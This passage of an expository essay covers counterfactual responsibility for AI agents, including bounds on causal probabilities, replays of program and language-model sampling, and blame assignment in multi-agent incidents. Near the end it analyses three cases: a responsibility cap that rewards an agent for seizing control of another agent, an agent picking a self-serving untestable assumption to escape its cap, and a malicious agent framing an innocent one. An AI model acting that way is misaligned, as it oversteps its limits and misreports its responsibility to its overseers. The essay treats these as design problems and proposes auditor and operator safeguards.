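Kazemi and colleagues propose restricting the alternative paths to those that the observed case still influences. In their experiments, the best policies under this restriction could be nearly as good as the best without it. The restriction suits an investigator explaining a past failure better than an agent estimating its responsibility in advance. The agent can't leave out alternatives just because they would lead somewhere very different.

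### Comparing strategies instead of cases

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) uses no couplings. In its main example, two cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have failed to stop the first car with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6.

For each group of agents, they keep that group's strategies fixed and let everyone else do whatever makes the outcome least likely:

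| Strategies kept fixed | Lowest chance of a crash |
| --- | --- |
| Both cars' | 1 |
| First car's only | 0.6 |
| Second car's only | 0.2 |
| Neither's | 0.12 |

The Shapley value then divides the avoidable part of the risk, 1 − 0.12 = 0.88, between the cars. The first car's share is ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64, and the second's is 0.24. The first car has the larger share because it was more likely to stop if it braked.

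Mu and Najib call this counterfactual responsibility, but it is on rung two. Each number in the table is the chance of a crash under some set of strategies, and the calculation uses no information about whether two outcomes would occur in the same case. For an agent acting alone, with the best available alternative as the comparison, the measure reduces to δ, so it is also a net figure.

A logic called PATL-SR includes the measure, so a designer can write a requirement such as "this car's responsibility for a crash within two steps is at most 0.3" and have a program check it against a model of the system. The memory needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. The same work also covers agents that subtract a multiple of their responsibility from their reward. It gives a way to compute strategies where no agent would gain by changing its strategy alone, for outcomes such as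 reaching or avoiding a given state.

For the handover, the measure depends on what the second agent *could* have done. Suppose the first agent hands over the job, and the second repairs misses at its usual rates. If the second agent could have repaired every miss by checking its messages more carefully, the first agent's responsibility for a lasting miss is 0.05 and the second's is 0.15. If the second agent could not have done better, the first agent's responsibility is 0.1 and the second's is 0. The coin flips don't show which is true, but an experiment could, for example by instructing the second agent to check its messages every minute and counting the misses that remain.

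## Experiments and replays that reach some counterfactuals

So far, an experiment has meant setting the action and recording the result. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) ask which rung-three quantities we could sample with other kinds of experiment. They call a distribution over potential outcomes *realizable* if some sequence of physical actions available to the experimenter produces samples from it in every model that fits the causal graph. This differs from identifiability, which means that we can calculate a quantity from the data we already have.

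### Recording what the agent was about to do

Their main case builds on a procedure that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl introduced in 2015. In the handover example, it works like this:

1. The first agent decides as usual whether to hand over the job.
2. A program logs the decision before it takes effect.
3. A coin flip determines whether the handover actually happens.
4. The experimenter records whether the second agent misses the command, and groups the results by the logged decision.

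An ordinary coin-flip trial doesn't record what the agent intended to do. This design does, and half of the cases in which the agent meant to keep the job still end in a handover. The miss rate among those handovers is P(Y_1=1 | X=0), a rung-three quantity.

When there are only two options, the agent could get the same number by subtraction, using separate records and experiments. Logging the intention doesn't narrow the range for p any further, but it supplies all the data from one set of cases, so conditions can't have changed between the two datasets.

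With three options, logging the agent's intention provides new information. Suppose the agent is inclined to hand over the whole job in 40% of cases, half of it in 30% and none of it in 30%. Handing over the whole job in every case would lead to a miss in 30% of them. Cases where the agent was already inclined to do this account for 18 percentage points. The other 12 could be split in any way between the other two groups, so in cases where the agent meant to keep the job, the miss rate after a whole handover could be anything from 0 to 40%. Logging the intention and then randomising the handover determines this rate.

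An agent can also use its logged intention to choose better. In the earlier example with habitual miss rates of 60% and 40%, each action leads to a miss only when the agent is inclined to take it. Doing the opposite of its inclination therefore never leads to a miss, whereas following its inclination leads to one in half of all cases and always keeping the job leads to one in a fifth.

Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a less extreme case. Someone wants to stay within a daily limit on social media, and the platform exploits her hidden preferences. She stays within the limit 65% of the time if she picks her phone or computer by inclination, and 70% if she picks at random. If she notes her inclination and then picks whichever device works best for people with that inclination, the figure is 75%. It rises to 80% if she also logs in on a random device first to see which advertisements she gets.

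### Why one case cannot show both outcomes

These experiments follow Raghavan and Bareinboim's basic assumption that a case can go through each causal mechanism at most once. Giving a patient a drug, then an antidote, then a different drug doesn't test the same case twice, because the patient may have developed a tolerance in the meantime.

Given this assumption, no experiment can sample a set of potential outcomes together if producing them requires some variable to take a value under two different settings. Otherwise some experiment can, provided that the experimenter can separately control what each variable receives from each of its direct causes.

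Suppose the first agent's handover notice goes both to the second agent and to a dashboard, which may show a warning. Write D_0 for the dashboard's response to a notice that there was no handover:

| Quantities wanted for the same case | Variable needed in two versions | Realizable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y_1 and the intended action | None | Yes |
| Y_1 and D_0 | None | Yes, by sending the two recipients different notices |
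| Y_1 and D_0, if the dashboard reads the second agent's queue and misses depend on that queue | The queue | No |
| Y_1, the intended action and the outcome it would have had | The miss | No |
| Y_1 and Y_0 | The miss | No |

The last row is the coupling that determines p. In *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim (2025) accordingly divide rung three into counterfactuals that experiments can sample and those they can't, and put the probability of necessity and sufficiency in the second group.

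The first part includes some useful quantities. In one of Raghavan and Bareinboim's examples, a college uses one program to screen applicants for admission and another to screen them for financial aid. The college wants to know whether an applicant who passed the first and failed the second would still have failed the second if they had been of another race. If race reaches the programs only through the applicant's name, the college can test this by sending the same application to each program under a different name. Of 1,000 simulated pairs of programs trained to satisfy rung-two fairness measures, nearly half had a discrimination score above 5%. Pairs trained on the rung-three measure almost always scored 5% or less.

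The same method separates part of the handover's effect on lasting misses. If the first agent keeps the job until the stop command arrives and hands it over immediately afterwards, the extra job can't cause the miss but can still interfere with the repair. The effect through the second agent, as defined in the previous section, still can't be identified, because it combines the repair choice that would have followed one version of the miss with the outcome of another version.

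Sending different inputs to different recipients requires an interface that allows it. Park and Lee (2026) point out in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* that an arrow in a causal graph doesn't show that such an interface exists. They study agents whose actions can include these split inputs. For example, an agent could give a doctor a patient's current health report and give an AI tool a report of the patient's health after taking up exercise. The best split-input action is at least as good as the best ordinary one, since an agent can always send everyone the same input, but there are more actions to try.

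### Choosing the next experiment

*Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2026) examines which further rung-three quantities become identifiable once an experimenter has data of this kind. Some important ones still cannot be identified, and the paper derives new bounds for those. In simulations, the extra data tightened the bounds.

An agent that can't afford every experiment has to decide which would narrow the bounds most. Suppose it has only these records of its habits:

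| | Miss | Catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Handed over** | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Kept the job** | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The probability of necessity and sufficiency is then between 0 and 0.6. The agent could run trials in which it always hands over, trials in which it never does, or both. In *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification*, Maringgele and Etesami (2026) define the *epistemic potency* of a set of experiments as the amount it is guaranteed to narrow the range, whatever the results. Either set of trials alone could leave a range as wide as 0.5, and both together could leave one as wide as 0.4, so their epistemic potencies are 0.1 and 0.2.

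Finding the most potent set of experiments within a budget is NP-hard, so an exact search can become impractical as the number of candidates grows. But two easy checks rule out many candidates. The first removes experiments whose results the agent could already calculate from the records. The second removes experiments that are useless on their own because everything connecting their results to the question passes through variables that the experiments fix. Together, the checks removed an average of 74% of candidates in random causal graphs and 63% in standard benchmark networks.

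Maringgele and Etesami also apply the method to a US health survey to estimate how much physical activity helps to prevent diabetes. The survey alone puts the effect on the chance of avoiding diabetes between −0.445 and 0.419. The best single experiment makes people active and is guaranteed to narrow this range by at least 0.50. The method also accepts assumptions as candidates, with penalties that the researcher sets, though a low penalty doesn't make an assumption true. If the researcher assumes a value for how often activity *causes* diabetes, the experiment that makes people active guarantees no more than before, but the one that makes them inactive now guarantees a reduction of 0.78. The best experiment therefore depends on what the researcher is prepared to assume.

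### Running the same case twice

A patient goes through each mechanism only once, but an engineer can save a program's complete state, run it, restore the state and run it again. If the second agent is a program, the engineer can save its memory and the state of its random number generator just before the handover decision, and record everything it receives afterwards, including network failures and the stop command. One run with the extra job and one without then give both Y_1 and Y_0 for the same case.

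The two stories from the start, which no number of coin flips could separate, give very different results in 1,000 such pairs of runs:

| Result of the two runs | Broken link | Sleeping agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Miss in both | about 200 | 0 |
| Miss only with handover | about 100 | about 300 |
| Miss only without handover | 0 | about 200 |
| Miss in neither | about 700 | about 500 |

Dividing the second row by 1,000 gives an estimate of p. Even 100 pairs would usually distinguish 0.1 from 0.3. A single pair can also refute an assumption from the earlier section on turning bounds into a number. A miss that occurs only without the handover refutes monotonicity, and a miss that occurs in both runs refutes opposition.

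The engineer can save effort by replaying only the handovers that ended in a miss. The share of these misses that the second agent would have caught without the job is the probability of necessity. If a coin flip decided which cases had a handover, multiplying this share by the miss rate of 0.3 gives p.

Replays are especially useful for rare disasters. In the earlier example with risks of 0.001 and 0.0009, the agent needed about 5.8 million ordinary trials to estimate the difference of 0.0001 to within half its value. If p is 0.0001, about 154,000 pairs of runs would estimate p equally well. In a sandbox, the disasters would also harm no one.

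These estimates are averages over past cases. They give the agent's expected responsibility for its next handover only if the next case is like the ones it has replayed.

### Replaying a language model's random choices

If the second agent runs on a language model, some of the noise comes from the agent itself. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and a program called a sampler picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) shows how to change part of a text and regenerate the rest with the same noise. Its sampler uses the Gumbel-max model described earlier and stores the state of the random number generator for each position in the text. Restarting with the same seed doesn't work, because the sampler would use the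 random numbers from the start of the original text for the first token after the edited part.

In one example, a model wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and loses everything. Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the old noise, it stayed the same until Maeve reached the island, but then she wished for her lost love to return and the story ended happily. So on the simplest measure, whoever chose the name Lyra was responsible for the sad ending.

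Replays can also reveal effects that don't show up in overall statistics. Chatzi and colleagues had a model invent census records where men and women had the same median income. They then changed each person's sex and replayed the generation with the same sampling noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

If no one recorded the noise, an analyst can try to infer it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) does this by drawing noise values that would have produced the observed text. Because many different values would have produced that text, this method gives a range of possible alternative texts, whereas recorded noise would give a single text.

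### A shared seed is a choice of coupling

Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that the alternative text isn't identifiable until someone specifies how the sampler works. The three handover simulators gave different values of p for the same reason.

Suppose the second agent's response to the stop command depends on one random choice, with a miss probability of 0.6 after a handover and 0.4 without one. The sampler draws a number U between 0 and 1. If it always lists "miss" before "catch", the agent misses the command when U is below 0.6 with the handover and below 0.4 without it, so p is 0.2. If it lists the likelier option first, "miss" comes first with the handover and "catch" comes first without it. The agent then misses when U is below 0.6 with the handover and at least 0.6 without it, so p is 0.6. These values are the two ends of the range that the miss rates allow. The agent's behavior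 is otherwise identical under the two orderings.

Replaying a real program with its own sampler and noise correctly shows what that program would have done, but it makes responsibility depend on the choice of sampler, a detail that affects no one. It also lets designers reduce an agent's measured responsibility without preventing any harm, by choosing a sampler that tends to repeat itself. The Gumbel-max sampler has this tendency. According to *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025), observing a token always makes the same token more likely in the alternative text. That is useful in *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which replays the noise behind a piece of student writing to produce a similar piece that would get a different score, but it isn't evidence about whether a handover caused a miss.

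Replaying a learned world model tells us even less, because its random numbers aren't the real system's noise at all.

An engineer who wants to avoid choosing a coupling can restore the second agent's state and the recorded network traffic but use a new seed for every run. Many runs with and without the handover give two miss rates for that case, which can be used in the usual bounds. If the rates are 0.9 and 0.05, the chance that the handover makes the difference is between 0.85 and 0.9. Averaging these ranges over many cases gives a range for p, which will be narrow if the recorded conditions largely determine what the second agent does.

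### Replaying incidents to assign blame

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system that uses replays to assign responsibility after something goes wrong in a group of AI agents. Each agent signs its messages and cites the earlier messages it is acting on. After an incident, the system discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome and grades the others with Halpern's later test for actual causes. It then reruns the incident without each suspected cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a set margin. A separate step checks whether each agent broke one of its registered duties.

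The replays are exact only if the model weights, software and simulated environment are fixed and the replays run one at a time. Running several at once can change the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore the rounding errors. Users don't control these conditions for models on a company's servers, so Audita can only run the replay many times and compare average risks, which is a rung-two comparison from a particular starting point.

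Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school maths problems, with some faults added deliberately. They measured the total difference between each method's degrees of responsibility and the correct ones:

| Method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Language model reading the log and naming a culprit | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without the check for duties | 0.408 |
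| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without access to the correct answers | 0.159 |

Replays alone did no better than changing one step at a time, so the improvement depends on the duties. The correct degrees in this test also depend on duties, which favours a method that uses them. In another test, changing only the standard for what counts as a breach changed who was culpable in 69.8% of incidents.

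Audita made no errors on the main structures in a set of simulated robot accidents, including ones with two sufficient causes or a missing halt command. In 300 accidents where no one was at fault, it assigned no blame, while language models given the logs always assigned blame to someone. The simulator was deterministic, and the language models in the maths test always chose the most likely token, so neither test addressed the choice of sampler.

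A malicious agent can make a victim score as responsible for harm by following the rule "if the victim sends its message, do harm, and otherwise behave". The harm then does depend on the victim's message, and an accurate replay confirms it. In all 600 incidents using Du and Chen's two versions of this attack, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility was 1. Audita never found the victim culpable, because the victim had broken no duty. But an agent that limited its expected responsibility on the simplest measure would have to give in to anyone who threatened to do harm if it acted.

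### Where replays fail

An engineer can replay only what someone has recorded and can restore. Du and Chen also tested Audita on a benchmark of 184 incidents that exist only as written logs. Without replays, it picked the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models reading the same logs. Replays also miss influence that wasn't recorded. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination to unrecorded channels, Audita missed part of the responsibility, though it didn't assign that part to anyone else.

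In the broken-link story, the misses in conditions 1 and 2 happen because the network is down, regardless of the second agent's seed. An engineer who restores the agent and its seed but connects it to the live network will probably find the link working, and may wrongly conclude that the second agent would have caught the command without the extra job. Replaying a recording of the original traffic avoids this error. But if the handover adds traffic, the recording from one run may be wrong for the other.

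No one can restore the human operator to an earlier state. A replay can send the recorded stop command at the recorded time, but this assumes that the operator would have sent it then whether or not the second agent had the extra job. If the operator tends to wait until a busy agent finishes its current task, the replay will count some misses that would not have happened.

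## Choosing an action when expected responsibility is only bounded

Replays can narrow the range for p, but an agent may have to act before anyone has run them. Suppose a designer forbids any action with an expected responsibility above 0.15, and the handover agent knows only the two miss rates from its coin flips. Its expected responsibility for handing over is p, which is between 0.1 and 0.3. On the simplest measure, if the agent keeps the job, it is also responsible for any miss that a handover would have prevented. The chance of such a miss is p − 0.1, which is between 0 and 0.2.

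### Applying the cap to a range

The agent could compare the cap with the top of each range, the bottom, or an average under some prior for p. It could also avoid p by using a measure that needs only the miss rates, such as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's δ or the strict rule that holds an agent responsible for every miss that follows its action.

| What the agent compares with 0.15 | Handing over | Keeping the job | Allowed |
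| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper bound | 0.3 | 0.2 | Neither |
| Lower bound | 0.1 | 0 | Both |
| Average, with all values of p equally likely | 0.2 | 0.1 | Keeping only |
| δ | 0.1 | 0 | Both |
| Every miss after the action | 0.3 | 0.2 | Neither |

The last two measures don't use p, but δ equals the lower bound, and the strict rule gives the upper bound whenever the two miss rates add up to 1 or less. A designer who switches to either measure is therefore still choosing between an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate.

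Checking only one bound against the cap gives the wrong result in one of the two cases. If the second agent is the sleeping one, the lower bound allows a handover whose expected responsibility is 0.3, twice the cap. If the network link is the problem, the upper bound rules out both handing over and keeping the job, although their expected responsibilities are only 0.1 and 0.

Different priors can give different average values of p but lead to the same decision. The agent may take either action if the average is at most 0.15, may keep the job but not take the other action if it is between 0.15 and 0.25, and may take neither if it is above 0.25. The four priors considered earlier gave averages from 0.167 to 0.24, so all four agents would keep the job.

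The choice of rule can also matter for an agent that has no cap but weighs the misses it causes against those it prevents. Suppose handing over another kind of job *lowers* the miss rate from 0.3 to 0.2. If handing over causes a miss with probability h, it prevents one with probability h + 0.1, and h can be anything from 0 to 0.2. The designer counts a miss the agent causes as 1.8 times as bad as one it fails to prevent. Handing over then scores (h + 0.1) − 1.8h = 0.1 − 0.8h, and keeping the job scores 0.

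| Rule | Calculation | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best worst case (maximin) | Handing over could score −0.06 | Keep |
| Smallest possible regret | Handing over could lose at most 0.06 compared with keeping, and keeping could lose 0.1 compared with handing over | Hand over |
| Average, all values of h equally likely | h averages 0.1, so the score is 0.02 | Hand over |
| Average, independent potential outcomes | h is 0.14, so the score is −0.012 | Keep |

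More trials would not make these rules agree. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* calls the choice between them an extra subjective freedom, which an investigator who uses only outcome rates doesn't have.

### When the cap forbids everything

The upper-bound rule forbids the handover agent both to hand over the job and to keep it, although it must do one or the other. This is only partly because the agent doesn't know the true values. In the sleeping-agent world, those values are 0.3 and 0.2, so even an agent that knew everything would have no permitted option.

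One obvious repair is to let the agent take whichever action has the lowest expected responsibility. This doesn't require p, because keeping the job always carries 0.1 less than handing it over. The same trick works for any number of actions, provided that "responsible" means that some available alternative would have avoided the miss. The expected responsibility for an action is then

P(miss under this action) − P(miss under every action).

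The second term is the same for every action, so ranking the actions by responsibility gives the same order as ranking them by miss rate. This is an instance of Koch and Imai's rule that a comparison may include any term that doesn't depend on what the agent does.

But the repair turns the limit back into a goal. Suppose the first agent could also seize control of the second and prevent every miss. After any other action, the agent could have avoided each miss, so handing over would carry an expected responsibility of exactly 0.3 and keeping the job exactly 0.2. Seizing control would carry 0 and be the only action within the cap, even without the repair. A limit on responsibility avoids such incentives only if keeping the job doesn't count against the agent. Beckers's two-step rule has the same problem, because its first step is to make the outcome as unlikely as possible.

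### A privileged default

A designer can avoid the deadlock by naming one action as the default and measuring responsibility only against it. Richens and colleagues define harm this way. The default's expected harm is zero in every causal model because the definition compares the default's outcome with itself. If keeping the job is the default, the agent may always keep it, and the upper-bound rule forbids only the handover. A cap on misses would no longer require the agent to seize control of the second agent, but it still wouldn't prevent the agent from doing so.

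The image-labelling software studied by Straitouri and colleagues uses such a cap. The user sets a maximum for the average harm, and the method looks for every setting that stays below it. One setting shows the full list of labels, which is the same as letting people work alone. This does no harm by definition, so at least one setting always stays below the maximum.

The drawback is that the agent's choice now depends heavily on the default. If the company normally hands jobs over, expected responsibility is 0 for handing over and up to 0.2 for keeping the job. The upper-bound rule then forces the agent to hand over, which raises the miss rate from 0.2 to 0.3. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever applies the definition. They suggest comparing a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment to one who gives it, but comparing a bystander with no duty of care to someone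 who does nothing.

A default can also protect a bad status quo. If the second agent missed 50% of commands without the handover and 30% with it, the upper bound for handing over would be 0.3, and a cap of 0.15 would forbid a change that prevents two misses in every ten cases. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* objects to this kind of asymmetry. Withholding a treatment from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would cure. The first counts for more only if we regard treating as "doing" something. Designers who use a default should therefore check that its miss rate, which an experiment can measure, is tolerable.

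### The case against using what no experiment can settle

Some statisticians would reject most of these rules, because they think p should play no part in decisions. Philip Dawid argued in 2000, in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals*, that the study of causes doesn't need potential outcomes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, extend this to choosing treatments. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he calls Pearl's approach to such choices "utterly meaningless". Together with *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, their case runs roughly like this:

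1. No experiment can show how the two potential outcomes go together in the same case.
2. There may be no fact of the matter, because both outcomes exist only if the world is fully deterministic.
3. No one can check, even afterwards, whether a decision based on them turned out well.
4. Choosing by outcome rates gives the best average outcome that the available information allows, so a rule that chooses differently costs lives.
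5. Decisions should therefore rest on outcome rates alone.

The first premise is true of p for patients, and for the handover agent if no one can replay its cases, but it is not true of every counterfactual quantity. Koch and Imai describe a doctor who wants to use the least invasive treatment that would keep the patient alive. The doctor's score for a treatment includes a penalty for each milder treatment that would also have worked. The average penalty depends only on outcome rates, as does the judge's average regret about needless detention. If the penalty is large enough, no score based only on the treatment and the actual outcome can capture the doctor's preferences.

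On the second premise, Dawid and Senn add that even in a deterministic world, we would lack the information to use the two outcomes, so our predictions would still be probabilities. They make an exception for mechanisms that are fully deterministic and completely understood. A program with a saved state and recorded inputs comes close to meeting both conditions, so the premise is much weaker for software than for patients. Koch and colleagues also show that their defence of counterfactual preferences holds whether the outcomes are fixed or random in each case.

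Such preferences can go round in a circle, however, if the comparison changes with the options on offer. Suppose there are three ways to hand over a job, and the second agent takes this many seconds to stop in three equally likely conditions:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Method B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Method C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

An agent that compares two methods at a time and prefers the one that is usually faster will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Sawant and Stensrud argued that this can happen. Koch and colleagues accept this, but prove that preferences derived in another way are always transitive. An agent could also compare all three methods at once. In *Potential Outcome Rankings for Counterfactual Decision Making*, Kawakami and Tian (2026) derive bounds on the probability that an action gives the best of all the available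 outcomes. In this example that probability is 1/3 for each method, so an agent using it has no reason to prefer any of them.

The third premise seems to me the strongest part of the case when a public authority makes the decision.

If a health service gives extra weight to counterfactual harm, patients can never find out which of them the policy spared. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* objects that such a policy forces everyone to accept an unverifiable metaphysics. Defenders of counterfactuals point out that courts already ask whether an injury would have happened "but for" the doctor's act. The article replies that malpractice law in the United States demands certainty about this, and that experiments can establish it, but only when everyone like the patient dies with the treatment and survives without it.

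The fourth premise is true if only the number of survivors matters. Whether anything else matters is a value judgement, and a judge or patient who cares who caused a death may knowingly accept a worse average outcome. For the handover agent, the action with the fewest misses also carries the least responsibility, so these two aims conflict only because of the cap or the default.

So the argument is a good reason not to treat a guess about p as knowledge, but it is a weaker objection to the bounds, because an agent can calculate both from miss rates that anyone can check.

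### What the agent's own intention reveals

Mueller and Pearl (2022) reply in *Personalized Decision Making* that combining experiments with ordinary records gives valuable information about individuals and leads to better decisions than experiments alone. In their example, a trial finds that 49% of both men and women recover with a treatment and 21% recover without it. Adding records of patients who chose for themselves whether to take it shows that the treatment harms no women, but that 21% of men would recover only without it.

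Dawid and Senn get more out of the same data by sorting patients according to what they would have chosen:

| Patients | Share of their sex | Recover if treated | Recover if untreated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men who want the treatment | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who don't | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who want the treatment | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who don't | 30% | 100% | 70% |

Doctors should treat all the women and let the men decide. Then 70% of the men recover, compared with 49% if doctors treat every man. A doctor who ignored the men's wishes and required the chance of benefit to be at least three times the chance of harm would treat none of them, because 0.49 is less than 3 × 0.21. Only 21% of the men would then recover.

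Sarvet and Stensrud prove that this holds generally. Whenever experiments and records together fix the chance of harm at a single value above zero, then for each intention, the treatment either can't harm anyone or can't help anyone. This is because the data fix the value only if, in each group, at least one of the two options leads to the same outcome for everyone. If untreated patients in a group always die, for example, treatment can't make things worse for them, and if treated patients always die, it can't make things better. Sarvet and Stensrud also prove that a counterfactual analysis detects some harm exactly when the treatment raises the death rate in at least one of the two groups. An analyst who takes intentions into account therefore never needs counterfactuals to detect harm.

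The worked case with p exactly 0.3 fits this result. Handing over carried an expected responsibility of 0.3 and keeping the job carried 0.2, so a cap of 0.15 forbids both, even though p is known exactly. But as we saw earlier, the agent can avoid all misses by doing the opposite of what it is inclined to do. The men in the medical example, however, should do what they want, so an intention is useful as evidence about the case rather than as advice.

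The agent's intention can also break the deadlock when p is still uncertain. In the variant where 50% of habitual handovers and 30% of habitually kept jobs ended in a miss, p was between 0.2 and 0.3. These are the ranges for each inclination:

| Inclination | Responsibility for handing over | Responsibility for keeping the job |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand over | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Keep | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

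Even the upper-bound rule now allows one action in each row. But if the agent's inclinations are unrelated to the background conditions, both rows have the original ranges and the deadlock remains.

All this assumes that the experiment and the records cover similar cases. Dawid and Senn doubt that this is often true in medicine. In the TARGET study of arthritis drugs, some centres compared lumiracoxib with naproxen and others with ibuprofen, under nearly identical protocols. The patients in the two groups of centres still differed in important ways, and so did the results for lumiracoxib. The handover agent can avoid this problem by logging its intention and then flipping a coin in the same cases. But its intentions might change after further training, or once it learns that a program will reverse them, and someone would then have to repeat the experiment.

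### Agents that consider only outcomes

Richens and colleagues argue that ignoring counterfactuals is dangerous. In one of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. One that penalises variance never makes the $10 trade, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, never reduces her expected return, because it doesn't count losses that the market would have caused anyway.

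This assistant can calculate harm because it knows that its choice doesn't affect what the market does. Their general theorem, described earlier, is that maximising any score based only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome can do needless harm after some change in how actions affect outcomes, even with retraining after the change. The theorem requires at least three actions, including the default, and a user who cares enough about outcomes that, for any two of these actions, the best result of either is better for the user than the worst result of the other.

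A version of the proof for the handover uses two worlds and two ways of handing over:

| Action | Miss rate in both worlds | Misses caused in world 1 | Misses caused in world 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the job (default) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over by message | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Hand over by shared queue | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Any such score has the same average in both worlds because the outcome rates are the same. The agent therefore does needless harm in world 2 if the message scores better, or in world 1 if the queue does.

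The theorem as worded has an exception, a score that rewards only the default. Such a score makes the agent keep the job in both worlds, which never does harm. The proof compares the other two actions with each other, so it works only if the agent chooses one of them. It also relies on ties. If the message had a miss rate of 0.19, choosing it would not count as needless harm in either world, because no other action would be as good on average.

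The larger difficulty is that an agent that penalises harm can't tell the two worlds apart either. It would need to know which world it was in to choose correctly, and it couldn't learn this from any number of ordinary trials. Choosing the action with the lower upper bound on harm doesn't help, because the bound is 0.2 for both ways of handing over. The theorem therefore gives designers a reason to find out how the second agent works, from its code or from replays. It doesn't show that an agent with only outcome data would do less harm by adding a guess about p to its objective.

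### An agent that chooses its own assumption

If the agent may supply that guess itself, it can choose one that permits what it already wants to do:

| Assumption | Handing over | Keeping the job | Allowed under a cap of 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity | 0.1 | 0 | Both |
| Independence | 0.24 | 0.14 | Keeping only |
| Opposition | 0.3 | 0.2 | Neither |

An agent that wants to hand over the job can assume monotonicity, and the results of its handovers will never contradict that assumption. Training that rewards finished jobs and penalises breaches of the cap would favour the same assumption, so an agent could adopt it without intending to deceive.

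An auditor could catch some agents that use different assumptions for different actions. Whatever p is, responsibility for handing over the job must be exactly 0.1 higher than for keeping it, so an agent that reports 0.1 for handing over and 0.2 for keeping has used a different assumption for each. Requiring one assumption for all similar cases would also stop the agent from switching assumptions when it suits. Neither measure would catch an agent that always assumes monotonicity.

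Someone other than the agent should therefore choose the assumption. Richens and colleagues leave the default to the practitioner, and Straitouri and colleagues let the user set the cap, but neither arrangement settles who should choose an untestable assumption about an agent's own conduct. The following division of work is only a suggestion. The agent would supply only the miss rates, which can be checked against later cases. The operator, or an auditor acting for the operator, would fix the assumption before the agent starts work, because the operator suffers when the second agent misses a command. The agent's developer is less suitable because it may profit from an agent that is free to do more.

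Without further evidence, the operator could have the agent keep the job by default and judge every other action by its upper bound. Anyone who wanted the agent to hand over jobs would then have to show that p is below 0.15. If the broken-link story is true, 1,000 pairs of replays would put p between about 0.08 and 0.12 with 95% confidence, and the operator could allow the handover. If the second agent is the sleeping one, the same test would put p at about 0.3, and the ban would stay. The operator or auditor should choose which cases to replay and which sampler to use, since either choice could change the result.
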